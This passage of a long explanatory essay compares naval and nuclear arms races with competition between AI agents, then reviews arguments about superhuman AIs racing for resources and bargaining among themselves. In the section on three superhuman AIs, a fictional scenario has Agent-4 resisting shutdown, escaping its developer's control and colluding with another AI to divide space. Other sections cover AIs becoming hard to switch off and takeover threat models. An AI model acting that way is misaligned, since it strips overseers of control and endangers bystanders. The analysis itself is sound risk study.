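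False alarms added to the pressure. In autumn 1908, a British officer in Berlin reported that Germany was secretly building an extra battleship. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers.

British naval spending rose from roughly £32 million in 1908–09 to £49 million in 1913–14. Germany's rose from about 230 million marks in 1905 to 470 million in 1913. When war began, Britain had 29 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers (faster ships with thinner armour), and Germany had 22. Germany had caught up a good deal in modern ships, but its whole navy was still less than half the size of Britain's by tonnage. Germany had won no concessions, and its fleet had pushed Britain closer to France and Russia. By then Germany had largely given up the race, because it couldn't afford both Europe's largest army and its second-largest navy.

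Who paid for an arms race depended on each country's tax politics. Britain's budget of 1909 raised taxes on high incomes and land to fund both battleships and old-age pensions, so the ships didn't simply replace social spending. Germany's national debt doubled between 1900 and 1908. In 1909 its parliament rejected a wider inheritance tax and relied mainly on taxes on goods such as beer, tobacco and matches, which take a larger share of income from poor families than from rich ones. The Federated Malay States, a British protectorate, paid for an entire battleship, HMS *Malaya*. They had no elected legislature, so their taxpayers were close to being bystanders.

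### The nuclear race

The table shows estimated numbers of nuclear warheads. The figures up to 2000 are by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen, republished in CNDP India's *GLOBAL NUCLEAR STOCKPILES, 1945-2009*. The 2026 figures come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* by Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), a page they have since updated.

| Year | United States | Soviet Union or Russia | World |
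|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 1950 | 369 | 5 | 374 |
| 1960 | 20,434 | 1,605 | 22,069 |
| 1967 | 31,233 | 8,339 | 39,903 |
| 1978 | 24,826 | 25,393 | 51,024 |
| 1986 | 24,401 | 45,000 | 70,481 |
| 2000 | 10,577 | 21,000 | 32,632 |
| 2026 | 5,042 | 5,420 | 12,187 |

The American figures are reliable. The NNSA, the agency that maintains US warheads, gives an official peak of 31,255 in 1967, only 22 more than the estimate. The Soviet figures are much less certain. *Global nuclear weapons inventories, 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) reports that countries have built more than 125,000 warheads, 97 percent of them in the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia.

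Judging by these numbers, the United States and the Soviet Union don't seem to have been matching each other. By 1960, the United States had almost 13 warheads for every Soviet one and was still building quickly. After 1967 the US total fell, while the Soviet total rose more than fivefold in 19 years. Warhead counts leave out size and accuracy, but part of the growth clearly had causes other than matching the other side.

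One cause was fear of weapons that didn't exist. *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal* (Schwartz, 1998) describes how Americans in the 1950s worried about a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", even though the United States was ahead in both. Air Force intelligence officers had assumed the Soviet Union would build thousands of bombers because the US Air Force was doing so.

The U.S. stockpile also grew because the Army, Navy and Air Force competed for nuclear missions and the money that came with them. A separate agency paid for their warheads, so they had little reason to ask for fewer. In 1956 and 1957, the Army's head of research requested 151,000 warheads for the Army alone. Schwartz reports that former officials thought the stockpile would have been much smaller if the services had paid for their own warheads.

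The main estimate of the cost comes from *Atomic Audit* (1998), edited by Schwartz. It puts US spending on nuclear weapons from 1940 to 1996 at about $5.5 trillion in 1996 dollars, or $98 billion a year. That was 29 percent of military spending and almost 11 percent of all federal spending. The expected costs of dismantling weapons and managing waste bring the total to $5.8 trillion. Bombs and warheads made up only 7 percent of this total, while aircraft, missiles, submarines and other means of delivering them made up 56 percent.

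The government had never added up these costs, so Schwartz's team pieced them together from budget records, including a formerly secret Pentagon database. The hardest costs to estimate were for equipment that could carry either nuclear or ordinary weapons. The team counted 15 percent of the cost of such general-purpose forces, or $1.2 trillion. Counting 20 percent would have added $400 billion. Schwartz considers the total a minimum, but Disarmament Diplomacy's *Study Challenges US Nuclear Costs* (1998) reports that the Pentagon disputed the team's figure of $35.1 billion for that year.

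The $5.5 trillion is everything the United States spent, including money for weapons it might have built even without a nuclear rival. In 1957, the head of the US Navy thought 720 warheads on submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, but the country already had almost six times that many warheads in total. Schwartz argues that at least hundreds of billions of dollars went to programmes that did little or nothing for deterrence, such as a nuclear-powered bomber that never worked. Workers and companies received much of the money, but their labour and materials could not be used for anything else. American taxpayers bore most of this loss, and they were not strictly bystanders.

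### Fallout in the Marshall Islands

Arms races harmed people living near test sites in a different way. Between 1946 and 1958, the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, Pacific atolls that it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The islanders couldn't vote in American elections and had no say over the tests.

The largest test, Castle Bravo, took place in March 1954 and was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. Fallout landed on 82 people on the atolls of Rongelap and Ailinginae, and the US Navy didn't evacuate them for about two days. It also landed on the 23-man crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

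In 2010, researchers at the US National Cancer Institute estimated how many cancers nuclear tests would cause among the roughly 25,000 Marshall Islanders who might have been exposed to fallout. They reconstructed the dose to each atoll's people and multiplied it by the cancer risk per unit of dose found in other exposed groups. They estimated about 170 extra cancers, or 1.6 percent of all the cancers these people would develop in their lifetimes, with a range of 0.4 to 3.4 percent. The share was much higher among the 82 people on the two worst-hit atolls, where the researchers attributed 55 percent of cancers to fallout.

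### Two ways to count deaths in the United States

The arms race led fairly directly to the harm from the tests in Nevada. American officials had shelved the idea of testing at home except in a national emergency. The first Soviet test in 1949 increased the pressure to move faster, and the Korean War then tied up the ships and aircraft that tests in the Pacific needed. Testing in Nevada began in January 1951, and a flyer told residents that they were in no danger outside the test range.

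Winds carried fallout across the continent, and rain brought it down on farms thousands of miles away. Cows ate contaminated grass and passed radioactive iodine-131 into their milk. The iodine collected in the thyroid glands of people who drank the milk. Most of the country's 160 million people received some exposure.

Official estimates use the same approach as in the Marshall Islands. The National Cancer Institute used data from fewer than 100 national monitoring stations, a denser network near the test site, and weather records to work out how much fallout landed in each county. Researchers then estimated doses and multiplied them by a known risk. If fallout raised each person's lifetime risk of a fatal cancer by 1 in 15,000, for example, it would kill about 10,700 of the 160 million, but nobody could tell which of the country's many cancer deaths it had caused.

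According to the National Academies (2003), a government study estimated about 11,000 extra deaths from the fallout of American and foreign tests. A separate official estimate of about 49,000 extra cancers covers only thyroid cancer, which most people survive. IEER, an American research institute, assumes that 5 percent of these cases are fatal, which gives about 2,500 deaths. Quartz's *US nuclear tests killed far more civilians than we knew* (2017) mistook the 49,000 cases for deaths. Its claim that testing killed seven to 14 times more people than experts had thought seems to depend on that mistake.

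In *Some Unintended Fallout from Defense Policy* (2021), the economist Keith Meyers compared how death rates changed in counties that received heavy fallout at different times. If deaths rise in a county after fallout arrives, but not in similar counties it hasn't yet reached, the difference may be due to the fallout. This method doesn't use doses or risk factors, and it can pick up deaths from any cause.

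After a county's first heavy fallout, its yearly death rate was higher by an average of 0.26 per 1,000 people. In a county of 50,000, that means about 13 extra deaths a year, three of them from cancer. Across the country, the increase adds up to about 359,600 deaths over ten years. A second method, which used the amount of fallout in each county instead of the date of its first heavy dose, gave between 87,700 and 279,900 deaths, depending on the adjustments. These estimates are about 8 to 33 times the official figure of 11,000.

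The estimates differ partly because the official method covers only cancer, while more than three-quarters of the deaths in Meyers's highest estimate had other causes. Radiation can damage the heart and the immune system, and a death certificate may not mention a cancer that contributed to the death. Meyers also found that each unit of fallout did more harm at low levels than at high ones, whereas standard risk models assume that harm rises in proportion to the dose. Because most counties had low levels, this raises the total.

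There are also reasons to doubt the higher estimates. Death rates started to rise almost at once and peaked after four or five years, which is early for most cancers caused by radiation. All but 148 of the 2,949 counties eventually received heavy fallout, so the highest estimate depends mainly on comparing counties hit early with counties hit late, and something else might have changed in those counties at the same time. Meyers checked for this by looking at deaths from car accidents, flu and pneumonia, which shouldn't depend on fallout, and found no clear rise. The estimates have also changed between drafts. An early draft, Meyers (2017), gave 330,000 to 441,000 deaths for 1951 to 1973.

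The official figure is a cautious estimate of one kind of harm and could easily be too low. Meyers's results are a good reason to look for other kinds, but they aren't reliable enough to replace it. Even by the official figure, the tests killed thousands of people in the country that conducted them, most of whom never knew they had been exposed.

Making the weapons did damage too. Many Navajo uranium miners developed lung cancer after working in unventilated mines that officials knew were dangerous. At Hanford, where the government produced plutonium, millions of gallons of radioactive waste leaked into the ground from tanks that were meant to be temporary. The United States also did much of its testing in a rush. Schwartz notes that 57 percent of the explosive power of all atmospheric tests was released between September 1961 and December 1962, after a pause in testing broke down and before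 a treaty ended most such tests.

### Do arms races lead to war?

A war can harm far more outsiders than the arms race before it. In the First World War, Germany turned from battleships to submarines, which sank merchant ships from neutral countries as well as enemy ones. Norway stayed neutral and lost about 2,000 sailors. The naval arms race contributed to those deaths only if it made the war more likely or more destructive.

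In an influential 1979 study, the political scientist Michael Wallace examined 99 serious disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1965. Arms races preceded 28 of them, and 23 of those led to war. Only three of the other 71 did. This would make arms races an excellent warning sign of war, even if they weren't the cause.

Critics objected to how Wallace counted wars. If three countries fight two others, there are six pairs of enemies, and Wallace treated each pair as a separate dispute. The two world wars therefore supplied many of his cases. In 1983, Paul Diehl combined such disputes and used a simpler test for an arms race, which required both sides' military spending to grow by at least 8 percent a year for three years. Three of the 12 disputes that followed an arms race led to war, compared with about one in seven of the others. Ten of the 13 wars began without an arms race. With 12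 cases, one more war would have raised the rate from 25 to 33 percent, so Diehl's result doesn't rule out a real effect.

Later studies partly supported Wallace. In 1997, Susan Sample reanalysed the data and found that disputes were more likely to become wars after both sides had built up their forces. The pattern was much weaker after 1945, possibly because nuclear weapons made leaders more careful. Studies that start from disputes miss any arms race that prevented a dispute. In 2005, Douglas Gibler, Toby Rider and Marc Hutchison avoided this problem by studying long-standing rivals whether or not they were in a dispute, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely.

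None of this proves that the weapons caused the wars, because countries that expect to fight also arm themselves. Charles Glaser argued in 2004 that it is more useful to ask whether a country had a better option than arming. If it faced a dangerous rival and attack had the advantage, arming may have been its best choice, and the danger came from its situation. If it could have been just as safe with fewer weapons, its build-up wasted money, frightened its rival and made war more likely.

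By this standard, Germany's naval build-up looks like a mistake. It didn't make Germany safer, and it gave Britain a reason to side with Germany's other rivals. How much the build-up contributed to the war in 1914 is less clear. The war began with a crisis in the Balkans, two years after Germany had started to prioritize its army over its navy.

### Deterrence and useful inventions

The largest benefit supporters of the nuclear race claim for outsiders is that it prevented a third world war. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other directly, and a war between them would have killed huge numbers of people in other countries. Sample's finding that build-ups became less dangerous after 1945 fits this view.

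The claim that nuclear weapons kept the peace during the Cold War can't be tested directly, because nobody can rerun the Cold War without them. Schwartz points out that the United States also had a large conventional arsenal to help keep the peace, and that keeping nuclear weapons on constant alert could easily have started the war they were meant to prevent. Deterrence is also an argument only for having enough weapons to retaliate. If 720 warheads were enough for that, deterrence can't justify racing to build 30,000 more. People in places such as Korea and Vietnam, where the superpowers fought through allies, didn't get the peace that deterrence supposedly brought.

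Military research has also produced useful inventions. The US Navy built the first satellite navigation system so that its nuclear missile submarines could find their position, and opened it to civilian ships in 1967. Orders for the guidance computers of Minuteman missiles helped the young microchip industry grow. Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen compared industries in rich countries and found that a 10 percent rise in government-funded research, much of it for defence, led companies to spend about 5 to 6 percent more on their own research.

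This is good evidence that publicly funded research can help people outside the military, but governments can fund research without an arms race. Most of the money in a race goes to things other than research, such as building more copies of existing weapons.

### How far the comparison with AI systems goes

States usually responded to each other slowly. Britain took about two years to approve and fund its full response to Germany's 1908 law, which left time for parliamentary debates and an election. The two bots that competed for one trade on Ethereum placed 85 bids in under 14 seconds. Outsiders have little chance to object during a race that fast. But a short race may have less time to do harm, and an owner can switch off an agent more easily than a government can scrap a fleet.

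Software is much easier to copy than a weapon. Spies helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb, but the country still had to produce the plutonium. An agent that obtains a rival's program can start using it at once, though each extra copy needs computing power to run. Easy copying makes leads less secure, and in contest models, rivals use up more of the prize's value competing for it when they can't hold on to a lead.

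Rising costs helped to end the naval race, and new weapons have mostly kept getting more expensive. By 1998, an American B-2 bomber was worth more than five times its weight in gold. Computing power, by contrast, has become cheaper. In Tullock's contest, rivals respond to a lower price by buying more and spending the same total, so outsiders can't count on cost to stop a race between AI agents the way it helped stop Germany.

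British officials misread a shipyard's early contract even though battleships are large, easy to count and useful for little except war. An AI agent's processors are harder to interpret, because the agent can use the same ones to serve customers or to prepare to overwhelm a rival. This makes false alarms more likely and the cost of a race harder to work out. Schwartz's largest uncertainty came from equipment with both nuclear and ordinary uses, and almost all of an AI agent's resources have more than one use.

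Deterrence works only on rivals that care about what they could lose. Soviet and American leaders knew that a nuclear war would probably kill them and their families. An AI agent might not mind being shut down, particularly if its owner can restore it from a copy, and it may not care about its owner's bill. It would then be more like the military services, which did not pay for the warheads they ordered, than like a government that has to raise taxes. An agent's designers could change this by giving it a budget and making it count spending as a loss.

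Voters had some influence over the naval race, but many used it to demand more ships. Marshall Islanders, including the people of Rongelap, had no vote in the United States and suffered some of the worst harm from its nuclear tests. People affected by a race between AI agents would usually be in a similar position, since they don't choose the agents' goals and may not know about the race. Unlike the islanders, those who live in a democracy can at least press for laws that bind the agents' owners.

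## Would a race between far more capable AIs leave humans the resources they need?

Laws that bind an agent's owner protect bystanders only while the owner controls the agent and the government is stronger than both. AIs far more capable than people might escape the control of owners and governments. If several of them competed for power, they might use up resources people need to stay alive, which would harm bystanders much more than slow websites or expensive electricity.

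The argument that they would do so has four premises:

1. Rival AIs gain an advantage over each other from more energy, matter and land.
2. An AI that holds back loses ground to those that don't.
3. Humans need some of the same energy, matter and land.
4. Nobody can enforce a limit on how much the rivals take.

If all four claims are true, the rivals keep taking resources until people have too little left. This can happen even if no AI dislikes people. The argument also doesn't consider whether any of the AIs want people to survive, and much of the disagreement is about whether that matters.

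### The Production Web

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) imagines a "production web" of automated companies. Companies adopt software that can do a manager's job, and those that automate slowly fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, until as a group they can run without anyone outside. People benefit for years, as goods become very cheap and workers who lose their jobs get generous payments. By the time people realise that the companies' goals don't include keeping humans alive, the factories are too well defended and too important to daily life to shut down. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, and humans die out.

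People need these things, but the competing AIs don't. The AIs could still leave people without them by damaging them as a side effect of the race.

Critch tells several versions of the story, all with the same ending. In one, software replaces engineers before managers, and in another, banks and regulators adapt for a while. Critch compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Similarly, fixing or closing one company might not help if another would take its place.

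Much of the story describes ordinary competition, in which customers get cheaper goods, but the fastest version is closer to an arms race. Three automated organisations cover the land with factories, each of which builds five more a day. If none ran out of materials, one factory would become 36 in two days and about 60 million in ten. When one organisation pulls ahead, the three divide the Earth into sectors to avoid conflict. Each then builds up and fortifies its own sector as fast as it can, in case of a later war. The agreement sets borders but doesn't limit this buildup, so the race continues and people still die out.

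### Would AIs that serve their owners do this?

Critics say that the story describes ordinary misalignment, the failure to make an AI pursue the goals its owner intended, in several companies at once. An AI manager that served its owners faithfully could compete just as hard, but because the owners need to eat and breathe, it would work to secure food and oxygen when they became scarce, or at least warn the board. The companies in the story do seem misaligned, since their true goals are opaque products of training.

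Defenders of the story answer that competition could still force faithful AI managers to act against their owners' wishes. Each board tells its AI to act faster because its rivals' AIs do, so the AI consults the board less and makes trade-offs that the board dislikes. Every board would like everyone to slow down, but none wants to slow down alone. This explains how owners could lose some control, but it doesn't explain very well why the companies would carry on until their owners suffocated, because AIs that served those owners would have an overwhelming reason to make a deal first.

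But AIs that faithfully serve their owners protect those owners, and most people might not own one. An AI that kept the air breathable for its owner would keep it breathable for the neighbours too. Land is different, because an AI working for its owner will buy a field if it earns more as a site for computers than as a farm. People who own nothing, and whose work nobody needs, can't outbid it unless a government gives them some of the money it collects by taxing the owners. AIs that served their owners would make extinction much less likely, but they wouldn't guarantee that bystanders had enough.

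### Why a rival might keep expanding

*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) gives a more formal reason to think that those who hold back lose ground. Hanson, an economist, wanted to explain why we see no sign of aliens, so the model covers any civilisation that spreads between the stars. Colonists send out "seeds", which land at "oases" such as stars, grow there and send out more seeds. Whoever reaches an empty oasis first keeps it, because property rights are hard to enforce on travellers moving at close to the speed of light. The colonists may start with many different values, but after enough generations, those at the frontier are the ones that do whatever it takes to stay there.

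This race is extremely wasteful. At a stable frontier, on average only one seed from each oasis survives to settle another, so if an oasis launches a million seeds, dust, radiation and breakdowns destroy 999,999 of them. Hanson compares the process to a wildfire that burns the kindling but leaves slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Similarly, resources that can't support fast growth survive because anyone who stops to use them falls behind.

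That is little comfort to people who live where the expansion begins. In Hanson's model, colonists shouldn't leave a place in earnest until growth there starts to slow. AIs that followed this strategy would first use whatever supported fast growth on Earth and in the rest of the solar system.

The strength of these pressures is uncertain. In a 1998 email exchange, Wei Dai asked whether each region would concentrate its resources on its borders and leave its interior relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interior would stay untouched for long, but said it would take a model to find out. *Space races* points out that settlers who travel very long distances in each step go through few generations, which gives selection less time to work.

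Selection could also act on AIs long before anyone leaves Earth. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that this requires only that AIs differ from each other, that new versions resemble old ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others. An AI that is hard to switch off will tend to outlast one that is easy to switch off, whether or not it has survival as a goal. Suppose 1 percent of agents have such a trait and spread 10 percent faster than the others in each generation. They would make up 54 percent of all agents after 50 generations and more than 99 percent after 100.

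This argument explains how AIs with harmful goals could become common even if many developers built safe ones, which Critch and Hanson leave mostly in the background. But selection can favour good traits too. Hendrycks lists usefulness to the user among the traits that help an AI spread, and buyers and regulators can reject dangerous products. Software can also copy itself almost without error, so harmful traits may rarely arise by accident. The argument is strongest if AIs design their own successors, or if careless owners gain such an advantage that others have to imitate them.

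### What it would cost to spare people

An AI in such a race can expand at full speed and still have other goals. Its designers could instruct it to compete first and create good lives later, once the frontier of expansion has moved on. Those instructions would add almost no mass to a probe. If they slowed it by one part in a trillion, it would fall behind by a hundredth of a light-year over ten billion light-years. The gap would never grow large, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

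Waiting doesn't help people who are already alive, though, because they need food and air during the race. Suppose two AIs start out equal and reinvest what they produce, except that one spends a share s of its output on people. If growth is proportional to reinvestment, then by the time its rival has grown G-fold, the more generous AI has grown by

G^(1−s)

The table shows what happens to the generous AI when G is 10,000. The last column applies Tullock's formula with a decisiveness of 10, a value at which small advantages matter a lot.

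| Output spent on people | Share of the two AIs' resources | Chance of winning a decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 49.8% | 47.7% |
| 1% | 47.7% | 28.5% |
| 5% | 38.7% | 1.0% |

Setting aside 1 percent of its resources for people does an AI little harm if it and its rival continue to coexist, but much more if they are heading for a fight in which a small lead is usually enough to win.

The share of an AI's output needed to support humans also shrinks as that output grows, because a fixed number of people need a roughly fixed amount. If their needs take 5 percent at the start, they take 0.0005 percent after 10,000-fold growth. Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the planet alone.

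But the AIs would start on Earth, where people already use the nearest land and power plants. If factories multiplied sixfold each day, as in Critch's fastest story, an AI that lost one day finding sites away from farms would have a sixth as many factories as its rival. The danger to people is therefore greatest early in the race, while the AIs are still small enough that leaving humans what they need would noticeably slow their growth.

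A limit would also be easiest to enforce early in the race, because rivals on one planet can watch each other in a way that probes near distant stars can't. Hanson (2008) writes that how our descendants treat their surroundings will depend on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era.

### Why rivals that could share might fight

Capable AIs might foresee the outcome of a race and agree to divide the resources instead. They could also merge into one AI, or build a third AI to enforce their agreement. Some of today's agents have already made truces over a shared program.

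War destroys resources, so both sides usually prefer some deal to fighting. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein applies a standard model of this bargaining to conflict between humans and AIs that are about as powerful as humanity. Two sides, A and B, want a pot of resources worth 1. A would win a war with probability p, and war destroys a share d of the pot. War is therefore worth p(1 − d) to A and (1 − p)(1 − d) to B. If p is 0.5 and d is 0.2, each side expects 0.4 from war, so both prefer any deal that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6. The range of acceptable deals is always as wide as the share that war would destroy.

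The range disappears if the sides disagree enough about who would win. Suppose A thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning and B thinks it has a 60 percent chance. With d still at 0.2, A wants at least 0.56 of the pot and B wants at least 0.48, for a total of 1.04. Goldstein expects such disagreements between humans and AIs because AI capabilities are hard to measure, the two sides have never fought before, and each may bluff. Two AIs might agree more easily if they ran the same simulations or inspected each other's code, but each would still have a reason to hide its best methods so that its rival couldn't copy or counter them.

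Even two sides that agree on the odds may fight if one is gaining strength. Suppose they divide a new pot worth 1 in each of ten rounds, and a war in the first round decides who gets all ten, with the winner receiving only 0.8 of each. Each side has an even chance of winning now, so the declining side can expect 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4 from war. From the second round on, its chance falls to 10 percent. The rising side could then expect 0.72 per round from war, so it would concede at most 0.28. Even if the declining side got the entire first pot, it could expect only 1 + 9 × 0.28 = 3.52 from peace, so it should attack at once.

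Both sides would do better with an even split in every round, which would give each 5. The rising side can promise this, but nothing makes it keep the promise once it is stronger. Goldstein notes that sudden shifts are especially dangerous, and AIs might improve in jumps or redesign themselves. Two AIs would face this problem just as much. In the earlier example of a leader and a laggard, a delay of days decided whether an attack could work. Some deals also shift power. If two AIs divide a supply of chips, the one that gets more will be stronger when they next negotiate.

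The AIs could solve this problem by merging if each could check that the merged AI would give its goals the agreed weight. If they instead built an AI together to enforce a deal, each side would need to check that AI in the same way, and neither would want to hand over power first.

Sides that fight may still want to limit the damage. In Goldstein's example, each side gets a payoff of 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does, while a side that limits itself alone gets nothing. Each side therefore wants to match the other, and needs an obvious limit that it can expect both to keep to, such as a ban on attacking cities. Humans and AIs may have few such limits available, because an AI may have no cities or civilians to protect in return. Two AIs have more in common and could agree to spare each other's data centres, but this wouldn't necessarily protect people living elsewhere.

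A war could also start by mistake. In another of Critch's stories, two countries connect their attack-detection systems to automatic retaliation, and one malfunction starts a war that kills everyone.

### Agreements that leave people out

AIs might bargain successfully with each other without helping anyone else. Hendrycks argues that AIs could learn to cooperate with each other because each has something to offer, while people would have little to offer them. Humans often cooperate with other humans but rarely with ravens. Similarly, European governments agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, without any African representatives.

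Goldstein leaves out AIs that are vastly more powerful than humanity. The bargaining model doesn't apply to them for the same reason it doesn't apply to people who step on ant-hills: the weaker side can't do the stronger side any significant harm. Short of that extreme, even a very weak side can get something. If an AI has a 99.9 percent chance of winning and war would destroy 0.1 percent of the disputed resources, the model gives humans between 0.1 and 0.2 percent. If those resources were the Sun's entire energy output, 0.1 percent would be about two million times what Earth receives now. But humans' share falls to zero if they can neither win nor do any damage, and they would then depend on at least one powerful AI wanting them to survive.

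### A scenario with three superhuman AIs

A fictional scenario from 2026, set in 2027, describes one such bargain in detail. In it, three American companies are within a month of each other, and a Chinese company is about six months behind. The leading company's AI, Agent-4, develops its own goals and resists shutdown.

Agent-4 secretly lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself, and that copy forms an alliance with the Chinese company's AI, Deep-2. When the US government learns that Agent-4 is probably misaligned, it orders a shutdown, but Agent-4 has already escaped to computers around the world. It publishes itself online and offers to help governments that fear American dominance, and more than a dozen start using it. Agent-4 and Deep-2 gain control over weapons in several countries and start preparing biological weapons. The United States relies on a third AI, Elara-3, which is loyal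 to it.

In December, Iranian drones strike an American company's data centre. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 percent, and they expect to fall behind as the United States uses its larger supply of chips to improve Elara-3. They therefore propose a deal that gives Deep-2 half of space, Agent-4 a quarter, and Elara-3 the remaining quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. The three AIs design a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the deal. The public hears only about an AI arms control treaty.

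In Goldstein's model, a side with a 10 percent chance of winning could get three-quarters of the pot only if war would destroy at least 72 percent of it. The scenario gives a similar reason for the lopsided deal. Elara-3 represents people who fear death and destruction, while Agent-4 and Deep-2 are more willing to gamble.

Under the truce, governments shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power until they have better ways to detect secret training. The shutdown badly damages the economy, and surveillance becomes stifling. Life later improves enormously, with a basic income for everyone, fusion power and space travel. But humanity has permanently lost three-quarters of space, and most people had no say in the truce.

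The scenario is a worked example and provides no evidence that AIs would behave this way. In it, people keep Earth because Agent-4 and Deep-2 care little about it and because Elara-3 negotiates for the United States. Without an AI like Elara-3, the others would have needed to satisfy only each other. The scenario's author also thought it plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war, and chose the version where it holds largely because that was easier to work out.

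## What stops a race, and does stopping it help outsiders?

The AIs in that scenario ended their race with a deal that suited them, and most people had no say in it. Smaller races can also slow down when effort becomes more expensive, a rule limits how much of it each rival uses, a small lead stops bringing a reward, or the rivals agree to hold back. Whether outsiders gain depends on what the rivals do less of and what they do instead.

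### Charging for effort

Take the raffle-like contest between two equal rivals for a prize of 100, where a unit of effort costs 0.1 and does 0.2 of harm to outsiders. Without a tax, the rivals use 500 units between them and do 100 of harm. A tax of 0.2 per unit raises the price to 0.3, so the total falls to

100/(2 × 0.3) ≈ 167 units

and the harm falls to about 33. The rivals still pay 50 in total, because in this contest they always spend half the prize. About 17 of that now buys compute, and 33 goes to the tax collector, which is just enough to compensate outsiders for the remaining harm if the government passes it on. The rivals are no worse off than before. The company that sells them compute loses two-thirds of its sales.

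Effort achieves nothing useful in this model, so an even higher tax would do more good. But real requests and computations often have some use, and a very high tax would stop the useful ones too.

A tax on units also limits the total better than a tax on spending if compute gets cheaper. If the price later falls to a tenth of today's, a tax of 0.2 per unit limits the total to about 238 units. A tax of 200 percent of the price also equals 0.2 per unit today, but it would fall with the price, and the total would rise to about 1,667 units.

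Some websites make visitors solve puzzles, which raises the price of a request in a similar way, but nobody receives the money. If a puzzle added 0.2 to the cost of each unit, the rivals would spend the 33 on processor time.

A tax that reaches only one rival works less well. If the other rival's owner lives in a country without the tax, the total is 250 units and the harm is 50. The taxed rival wins only a quarter of the time, so its owner has a good reason to move there too, which would bring the total back to 500.

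In April 2012, Canada's market regulator began charging traders in proportion to the messages they sent, which is close to a tax on effort. According to *High Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades* (2019), high-frequency traders then sent about 20 percent fewer messages a day. Malinova, Park and Riordan (2013), in *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?*, found that trades, quotes and cancellations fell by 30 percent across the market, but the gap between buying and selling prices rose by 9 percent. Institutions paid more when they traded at the quoted price, while the cost to small investors didn't change.

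Traffic fell, but some of the people it was supposedly hurting paid more. A likely reason is that the fee applied to defence as well as attack. A firm that posts offers has to send a message each time it updates one, and if it updates less often, it needs a wider margin to protect itself. A tax on crawlers' page requests would have less of this problem, because the requests themselves slow the site down.

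### Limiting the amount

A cap costs the rivals less than a tax does. If each rival in the same contest can use at most 50 units, both use all 50, because each would like to use more. Each still wins half the time, but together they pay 10 instead of 50, and the harm to outsiders falls to 20. Unlike a tax, the cap raises no money to compensate outsiders.

Caps can also lock in a lead. Suppose a regulator bases them on past use and allows one rival 150 units and the other 50. The harm to outsiders is 40, still much less than with no cap. But the smaller rival wins only one time in four, and its cap prevents it from catching up by trying harder. It ends up with 20, compared with 25 in the uncapped race.

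For agents that share an online service, software can enforce the cap. *HIVEMIND* (Agyemang, Kponyo and colleagues, 2026) describes running 11 coding agents at once through a single account with an AI provider. Three crashed when their connections failed, after each had used about 45,000 tokens, the small pieces of text that providers bill for. The researchers believe all 11 would have finished if the agents had started five seconds apart.

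The program HiveMind sits between the agents and the service and limits how many requests are open at once. It raises the limit gradually while the service responds quickly, and halves it after an error. It also resends failed requests itself, because agents that retry on their own tend to do so at the same moment and overload the service again.

In tests with at least ten simulated agents and a simulated server, 72 to 100 percent of the agents crashed without HiveMind and 0 to 18 percent crashed with it. Tokens wasted on agents that later crashed fell by 48 to 100 percent. Runs took longer because agents had to wait their turn. Limiting open requests wasn't enough by itself, since 9 of 11 agents still crashed when HiveMind did nothing else. When it did everything except resend failed requests, 7 of 11 crashed.

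The results depend a lot on the simulation, in which an agent stops for good at its first unrecoverable error. On two real servers running small models, all ten agents finished with or without HiveMind, because those servers already queue requests. Chance also affected the results. With HiveMind fully switched on, the same 11-agent test produced two crashes in one run and none in another.

These agents had one owner and weren't trying to beat each other. A rival with a different owner could bypass HiveMind and contact the service directly, so the service they both use has to enforce any cap on rivals. Even then, an owner can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) mentions security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only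 about 17,000 people.

Another customer of the same service would probably benefit from a working cap, because fewer repeated requests would interfere with its own. None of the HiveMind tests included such a customer.

### Making a small lead worth less

Share traders pay for tiny gains in speed because exchanges handle orders one at a time. In a *frequent batch auction*, the exchange instead collects orders for a short interval and then matches them all at a single price. Suppose the interval is a tenth of a second and one firm is 10 millionths of a second faster than another. Being faster helps only if news arrives during the 10 millionths of a second when the faster firm can still meet the deadline and the slower one can't, which happens one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, both get their orders into the same batch and have to compete on price.

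In *Experiments in High-Frequency Trading*, Aldrich and López Vargas (2019) compared continuous trading with batch auctions in a laboratory, using 24 groups of six people. Participants could post offers, try to snipe other people's outdated offers, or stay out, and they could pay for a faster connection. Depending on market conditions, 56 to 69 percent paid for speed under continuous trading, compared with 20 to 31 percent under batch auctions. The gap between the best buying and selling prices was 54 to 79 percent smaller with batch auctions, so the simulated investors paid less to trade.

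In theory, everyone should have bought speed under continuous trading and nobody should have under batch trading. The batches lasted 3 seconds and the faster connection saved 0.4 seconds, so speed could still help about 13 percent of the time. A programming error also gave earlier orders priority within a batch, which, if anything, made speed more attractive.

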